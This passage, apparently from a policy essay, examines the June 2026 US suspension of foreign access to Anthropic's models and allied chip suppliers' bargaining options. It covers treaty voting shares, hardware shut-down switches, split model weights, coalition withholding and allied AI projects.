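Washington relaxed the order in stages. In the week of 22 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That same week the Dutch and the Commission signed Pax Silica, a text about access to the "full stack", while their own citizens could not use the models at the top of that stack. On 30 June Washington lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide.

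Allied supply seems to have made no difference to how the order worked. Dutch and Korean users got neither an exemption nor an earlier return than others, and the order covered a Korean memory engineer and a Chinese one alike. Three Pax Silica founders, Japan, South Korea and Britain, fared no better than Canada, which had not signed. Officials may have written the order in a hurry, and nationality is a simple test to write down. But ten days later, when they had chosen more than 100 American organisations, they still had no exemption for suppliers.

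### What the suppliers said

Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded mildly to the order, saying that nobody had done anything wrong and that the lesson was to "build out and diversify". President Macron, whose country supplies less of the chip chain, more harshly called the American reaction "strictly nationalist". European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that solutions should not discriminate against partners. In the remarks Al Jazeera reports, none of the three mentioned machines, memory, uranium or anything else that his country or bloc sells to America.

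South Korea's science ministry was still checking the facts with Anthropic on 14 June, according to 서 (2026), in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중*. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for Seoul to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage and to develop its own models, but the government had not announced either as policy.

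On 17 June, two Dutch members of parliament from D66, Prime Minister Jetten's party, sent the government questions about the shutdown. Aerdts (2026) answered them in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* on 31 August, two months after the models came back. Sjoerdsma's statement on joining Pax Silica cites the Netherlands' "unique, leading role" in chips as a reason to expect trade and jobs, but does not mention Anthropic.

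Al Jazeera's report quotes Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, as saying that Britain could not "continue like this and remain sovereign". Serving British and Japanese leaders had a chance to raise the matter in private at the G7 summit in Evian, France. On 15 June representatives of several members asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a scheme that would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced models, but they reached no agreement. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports their argument that allies with better models could defend themselves better against China.

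The allies appealed to a shared interest and did not, at least in public, point to the inputs they supply. They had decent reasons. Everyone expected the suspension to be short, and threatening ASML's deliveries over a few weeks without Fable would have been far out of proportion. The Dutch also had the MATCH Act to worry about. Someone may have raised chips privately in Evian. Still, this was an unusually good occasion for a supplier to link its inputs to access, and no government is on record as having done so.

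### Who got the models back

Fable returned to users everywhere, including in allied countries. Mythos is still available only to selected users. At the start of July, Anthropic and the administration were still planning to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission did not have Mythos and hoped to get it through talks with Anthropic. In the meantime it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

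Some Korean companies were further ahead than the Commission. 卜 reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were all in Glasswing before the order. The programme exists to find flaws in important software, which all three companies run. For Samsung and SK Hynix, membership may also have been partly a reward for supplying memory chips, but SK Telecom doesn't make memory. Membership did not protect them on 12 June either.

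The two memory makers also bought shares in Anthropic, in a $65 billion funding round that 卜 says helped prepare the way for cooperation on chips. This appears to be the round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, all the investors in it together bought less than 7 percent of the company (65/965), and the Korean companies bought only part of that. Even so, these shares are the closest thing any allied supplier has to a lasting claim on the returns. Samsung still owned its shares during the eighteen days when it could not use the model. But it holds them as an ordinary investor, with no right of access, and the South Korean government has no part in them.

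Allies have gained no visible place in decisions about model releases. To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove's account of the terms mentions no role for foreign governments. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, defended the June order as protection for allies' infrastructure too (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). He may have been sincere, but the US government decided for its allies what would protect them. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

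### Agreements with one country at a time

A clause tying supply to access would more naturally appear in a bilateral agreement, where each side knows what it is exchanging. The United States signed technology agreements with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea the following month. They cover joint research, AI exports, common standards and the protection of sensitive technology. All three are memoranda that express intentions, and none makes the supply of any input conditional on access to American models. Taiwan's January 2026 memorandum and South Korea's investment pledge do not include such a condition either, as they concern only money and tariffs.

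In December 2025 Washington paused work on the British technology agreement, reportedly because of disputes over British food standards and the tax on digital companies. A memorandum that one side can suspend over unrelated trade disputes gives an ally little assurance of access to a model.

Promises of chips have mostly been sales. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and several Korean companies, including Samsung and SK. At an assumed $35,000 each, the buyers would pay about $9 billion for hardware that contains a good deal of Korean memory. Days later President Trump said in a television interview that only the United States would get the most advanced chips. He did not ban the Korean sale, but South Korea would have had no agreement to cite if he had.

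American policy came closest to favouring the suppliers as a group in January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of AI that let eighteen partners import advanced chips almost freely and set limits for most other countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada were among the eighteen, but they may have been included because they are close partners with strict export controls, not because of what they supply. Nobody had bargained for the status, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. The suppliers could still buy chips afterwards, but they no longer had an advantage over other countries.

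The clearest exchange of this kind involved the United Arab Emirates, which supplies none of the inputs covered here. In May 2025 it reached an understanding with Washington that would reportedly let it import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and it promised to invest in American data centres. The Emirates needed American licences for those chips, so it was bargaining for something a Dutch buyer could already get by placing an order. This may partly explain why allied governments never asked for a clause on access, since until June 2026 they had little reason to think they needed one.

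### How much the allies gained

The allies arguably did well. Their companies sell as much as they can make, and the current American chip tariff exempts processors for data centres. The suspension cut allied customers off from Fable for only eighteen days, about 5 percent of a year. The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before their release. Few countries outside the alliance have anything comparable, and a government that wanted prosperity and good software but did not seek to share control could call this a success.

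These returns are hard to credit to supply. Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can pay for Fable, whether or not that country makes anything for a chip factory. The British institute's access depends on the skill of its staff, and the tariff exemption covers chips from any country. If the Netherlands had never had ASML, its hospitals would probably have had the same access to American models in 2026 and lost it on the same day.

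Supply may still have an indirect effect, because American AI companies want allied customers and smooth deliveries and so have good reason to press Washington to keep both. But the first restoration went to American organisations, and Lutnick attributed the second to two weeks of work with Anthropic. Neither fact is evidence that allied complaints did much to shorten the ban.

The next restriction may be harder to protest against. In June the allies knew which models they had lost, because those models were already on sale. That same month Washington asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic now shows its models to federal officials first. If those officials hold a model back before it is announced, an allied government may not learn for months that there was a model to request.

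## Ways to make an allied share hold

An ally with a seat inside the American AI effort would at least know about a new model before its release. No ally has such a seat, but researchers have worked out in some detail how a shared project could divide votes, computers and the models themselves. They have also suggested ways for allies to bargain from outside the project, or to depend on it less.

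### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought published a draft treaty for an international AGI project, which it called a work in progress. It modelled the treaty on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because of their place in the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part, but Taiwan could apply later.

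The founders would pay for the project and agree not to train the largest models outside it. In return they would get a share of the profits, the right to buy the best processors, and votes in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to non-members that follow the project's rules. New members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but any companies among them would get no votes.

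Most decisions need only a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The table shows how the votes would divide if the non-members' 10 percent carried no vote, as Forethought seems to intend. The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| Who has bought the last 23 percent | United States | Other eight founders | New member countries |
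|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Countries hold 11 of the 23 points | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| Countries hold all 23 points | 58% | 17% | 26% |

In the first two rows, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes, and the allies can't block anything. In the last row, the eight founders could block a major decision only with about two-thirds of the new members' votes.

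In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, a second condition that is missing from the draft treaty. That means six of the nine, so any four, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block a major decision. An ally negotiating from this draft should therefore care much more about restoring that condition than about its percentage of the equity.

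Even with the condition restored, allies could stop an action but not compel one, as with Britain's right of consent under the Quebec Agreement. Deploying a model is a major decision, so Washington could keep a model from its allies by voting no. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so Washington could vote down any penalty for its own breach.

The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with interim terms, and its permanent terms were better for America's partners. The American share started at 61 percent, and the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 percent. But by then Intelsat needed its other members more than it had in 1964. After AGI, the United States would probably need its allies less, so they would have less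 bargaining power when negotiating the permanent terms.

Forethought suggests that chip-chain countries could persuade Washington to sign by threatening to withhold processors, EUV machines and other chipmaking equipment, or to supply China instead. Allies could also threaten to close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Forethought mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as extreme options. The draft treaty gives founders no right to suspend deliveries after an American breach. Adding that right would make sense because it would work outside the voting system, much as Canada's dams give it leverage under the Columbia River Treaty that no American vote can remove.

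### Consultation without a vote

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, which Washington might find easier to accept. The allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and energy. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Washington would make the decisions after consulting the other partners, who could object or withdraw.

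Belfield thinks the allies could get decent terms because they might otherwise pool their resources in their own project. But Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could risk losing American protection, or that Britain or France would replace it. The right to withdraw is worth much less once an ally has handed over its money and researchers.

The partnership's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and make parts while the United States leads. In 2019 Washington removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkish companies made about 900 of the aircraft's parts and Turkey had paid more than $1 billion. The Pentagon moved the work to other suppliers over the next few years.

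Under one option in Belfield's plan, the project would transfer a finished model to a licensed organisation in each member country, instead of letting members use it only through American servers. If the United States cut off access, an ally would still have a working model, as long as it had the chips to run it. The copy would soon fall behind newer models, but it could keep hospitals and ministries running while the two governments argued.

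### Chips in exchange for models

Forethought has also suggested a simpler exchange, in which middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. Their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If Washington broke the deal, the allies would turn to China. Forethought considers this the only sensible alternative, and argues that it gives the allies leverage only if the threat is credible.

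American export law is the most immediate obstacle to an ally switching to China's side. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports to China itself, but Washington could extend its own controls again if the Dutch loosened theirs. An ally that switched would therefore have to break openly with Washington, not just redirect some orders. China's promises could also prove as unreliable as America's. Leicht, who wants the United States to remain the preferred partner, asks whether Chinese developers would keep releasing strong models openly once other countries depended on them. Beijing could cut off access too, and by then the ally would have lost American protection.

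A simulation in *GPS-Bench* (2026) also suggests that such a switch is unlikely. Language models played the governments and companies in the chip dispute, using each one's documented record. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members from both the American and Chinese sides. The chip-supplying states joined the Western side. In another version, each player had to include a rival, and about half of the 72 coalitions included both sides, but they still did not trade the most advanced chips. This is weak evidence about a future crisis, because the models relied on how governments behaved in the past.

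Forethought is right that an ally needs an alternative to American AI, but the ally could buy Chinese AI without selling China the means to make it. A Dutch hospital, for example, could run an openly released Chinese model without ASML shipping any machines to Shanghai. This would raise the ally's outside option in the bargaining formula. Full access to China's best models would raise it more, but a threat to use open models would be much easier to believe. The ally could also stop supplying the United States without supplying China instead.

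Some of Forethought's other suggestions need no threat. Allies could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in the AI companies once they list on the stock market. They could also use American models so widely that the companies would lose a lot of revenue by cutting them off. All of these would give the companies reasons to lobby for the allies, but the companies would still have to obey an order from the American government.

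### Computers, switches and divided models

Forethought proposes three safeguards against an American takeover of the project, although its draft treaty includes only the first.

**Data centres in several countries** would keep half of the project's computers outside the United States. Inspectors could check this quite easily by counting processors and measuring electricity use. But the United States would still have the other half, along with any private data centres outside the project. Spreading the computers out could also slow training. In an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Belfield also notes that more sites are harder to secure.

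**Shut-down switches** would let the other founders stop the data centres if Washington seized them. Belfield describes two ways to build such controls into chips. In one, a chip slows down or stops unless its small security processor regularly receives a renewed digital certificate from another party. In the other, the chips will not start a training run until every party has approved it.

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to the switches but does not specify how many would have to agree to use them. If any one of the nine could stop the project, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of doing so through error, hacking or a quarrel, the chance of an unwanted shutdown would be almost 9 percent a year (1 − 0.99⁹). If three had to act together and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall below one in ten thousand a year. Washington would then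 have to win over six of the eight allies to prevent the others from shutting the project down. Three therefore looks like a sensible number, although a single software flaw could still affect all the switches at once.

Allies could test the switches by withholding certificates from randomly chosen chips. But American companies design most of these chips, and a government that held them could look for ways around the lock. It could also build a second project with chips that had no lock. The allies would be well placed to notice such a project, because they make so many of the parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for halting the most advanced AI, argues that inspectors could monitor chip production through memory, chip fabrication, packaging and EUV machines. If memory makers had shipped 80 million stacks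 for processors that use eight each, inspectors would know to look for up to 10 million processors. This check will become less reliable as American factories make more of the parts.

**Divided model weights** would prevent any one country from opening the project's stored models. The project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split the decryption key this way. Just as two points fix a straight line, six points fix a more complicated curve that contains the key, while five reveal nothing about it.

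Under the six-of-nine rule, the eight allies could unlock the model without Washington and run it on their half of the computers. This would come closer to an enforceable share than anything else Forethought proposes for the project. But a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever runs the data centre might copy them then. The allies could check that their parts of the key worked, but they could never prove that no other copy existed. American researchers who knew how to make the model could also train another one.

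Forethought's plan for middle powers goes further in two ways. It suggests allies could threaten to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. Few governments would believe this threat, since carrying it out would mean attacking the nuclear power that protects the allies. Forethought also wants superintelligence that refuses to help any country crush others. Inspectors might manage to check how developers trained such a system, but they would also have to establish that nobody could later retrain, replace or defeat it. Forethought compares establishing this to predicting the winner of a civil war.

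### Withholding together

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, thinks allies should pool their chokepoints before trying anything more expensive. The essay draws on a proposal by Judith Dada in *The Economist* that would combine Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent.

Pooling the hardware inputs would not make a halt more complete, because an AI processor needs lithography, memory and materials in more or less fixed proportions, and extra memory can't make up for a missing chip layer. Once stocks run out, any one of the three countries can stop production as completely as all three together, but it lacks the ability to withstand the American response.

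That response has limits, because tariffs and export bans also hurt Americans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan withhold supplies to demand guaranteed access to American models, which is worth 30 units to each of them. Washington can inflict 60 units of harm in total before the damage at home becomes too great and it concedes. It divides that harm equally among the countries still withholding supplies.

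| Countries withholding | Harm to each | Value of access to each | Net result for each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | −30 |

A country acting alone would lose 30 by holding out, so it would give in. If all three held out, each would gain 10.

Washington's obvious reply is to make separate offers. It could give Japan guaranteed access immediately and promise not to retaliate against it. Japan would get 30 instead of 10, and the other two would expect to gain nothing by holding out. South Korea might then accept limited access worth 5. The Netherlands, left to face all 60 in retaliation alone, would give in for nothing. Washington would have granted access worth 35 instead of 90.

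A member that defects from an oil cartel can sell more oil immediately, but Japanese materials would be no use to American buyers while the Dutch machines were still missing. Japan's defection would hurt its partners mainly by leaving them to face more of the retaliation. It could also make Japan's own guarantee less secure, because Washington could cancel it later, when Japan would have to respond alone.

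The three could make defection expensive by each giving the others a deposit that it would forfeit by leaving. In this example, Japan would gain 20 by leaving, so a deposit of more than 20 should keep it in. The members could also agree to share losses, because in practice Washington would not spread the harm evenly. If the Netherlands bore all 60, South Korea and Japan could each pay it 20.

A real coalition would be less safe than the table suggests. Washington could take some measures against several countries at once with little harm to itself, such as delaying weapons deliveries or intelligence. Brookings expects it to consider chip tariffs, new conditions on processors and cloud services, and pressure through security ties. South Korea and Japan depend heavily on American protection, which money from a common fund could not replace.

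guywj accepts that Washington might pick allies off one at a time. The essay's main argument is that building a separate allied model would carry the same political risk at a much higher price. If the pooled threat failed, the allies would have lost far less money. If they stayed together but still could not get access, they could use the same alliance to build a model.

### Building an allied model

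In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of countries other than the United States and China. Members would pool computers, researchers and data, and share the resulting models. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in such countries. That figure includes many who now live in America and might not want to leave.

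The Blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the hardware for a leading cluster about $21 billion. The hardware figure already looks too low, since a one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion with its chips. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years. It would need about three million advanced Nvidia processors, which together with their data centres would cost $275 billion to $300 billion. Staff would cost another $65 billion, and measures to keep voters' support, such as electricity subsidies, about $80 billion. By comparison, the EU's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing sites aims for about €30 billion of public and private money, according to Brookings.

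Leicht expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. Reed's interview with Leicht is dated 19 June 2026, so the estimate would now be close to $600 billion.

The members would own the model, and Washington could not switch it off. But they would still need American processors to train it, so Washington could try to stop the project before it began. The draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026 warns partners against "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so the wording could cover an allied project too.

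Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the processors, the coalition would restrict EUV machines, materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. The threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, which has influence in Washington and would lose both parts and customers. The threat would have to work only until the processors arrived. The members would then have a stock of working machines, so their position would, unusually, improve with time. Leicht thinks Washington might let the sale go ahead because it would not expect the project to succeed.

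Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join at first, but the shield would be much weaker with only those members. They have the lithography machines and mirrors, but not South Korea's memory or most of Japan's materials. To discourage defection, Leicht would have members commit most of their money and other resources in a form they could not take back, but doubts that enough governments would agree to pay.

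### Buying American AI on better terms

For now, Leicht prefers a cheaper approach called compute for access. An ally helps an AI company build a data centre quickly, and the company promises to offer new models in the ally's market on the same terms as in the American market. In the interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that no existing deal included such a promise.

The ally would be offering speed more than cheap electricity. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a country that could open a one-gigawatt site a year early would save the company more than $5 billion. The country might reasonably ask for a promise of equal access in return.

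Leicht would rather allies make these deals with companies than with Washington, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. A company that had promised equal access would have a reason to lobby against restrictions that made it break its contract.

The June suspension shows how little a promise of equal access might cover. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the loss of Fable did not violate equal access, since American users had lost the model too. A few days later, Washington let selected American organisations use Mythos again while foreign ones waited. Leicht had already treated models this sensitive as a separate problem, for which an ally's companies and agencies would also have to meet security standards that Washington would probably set.

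Leicht describes three risks for a country that imports AI: a supplier may raise prices, ration computing power or cut the country off. The country can deal with price rises by making it easy to switch suppliers, and with rationing by spreading its use across data centres in several places. Leicht thinks no country can fully avoid the risk of being cut off. But it can keep secure computers for its most important government work and help maintain a weaker model, such as one from the French company Mistral, as a fallback.

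Chatham House describes a fuller dependence, in which a country commits to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and does not pay to build a specialised position of its own. This saves money but leaves the country with nothing to withhold if the guarantee fails. The Netherlands or South Korea could buy American AI on these terms and still keep its place in the chip supply chain.
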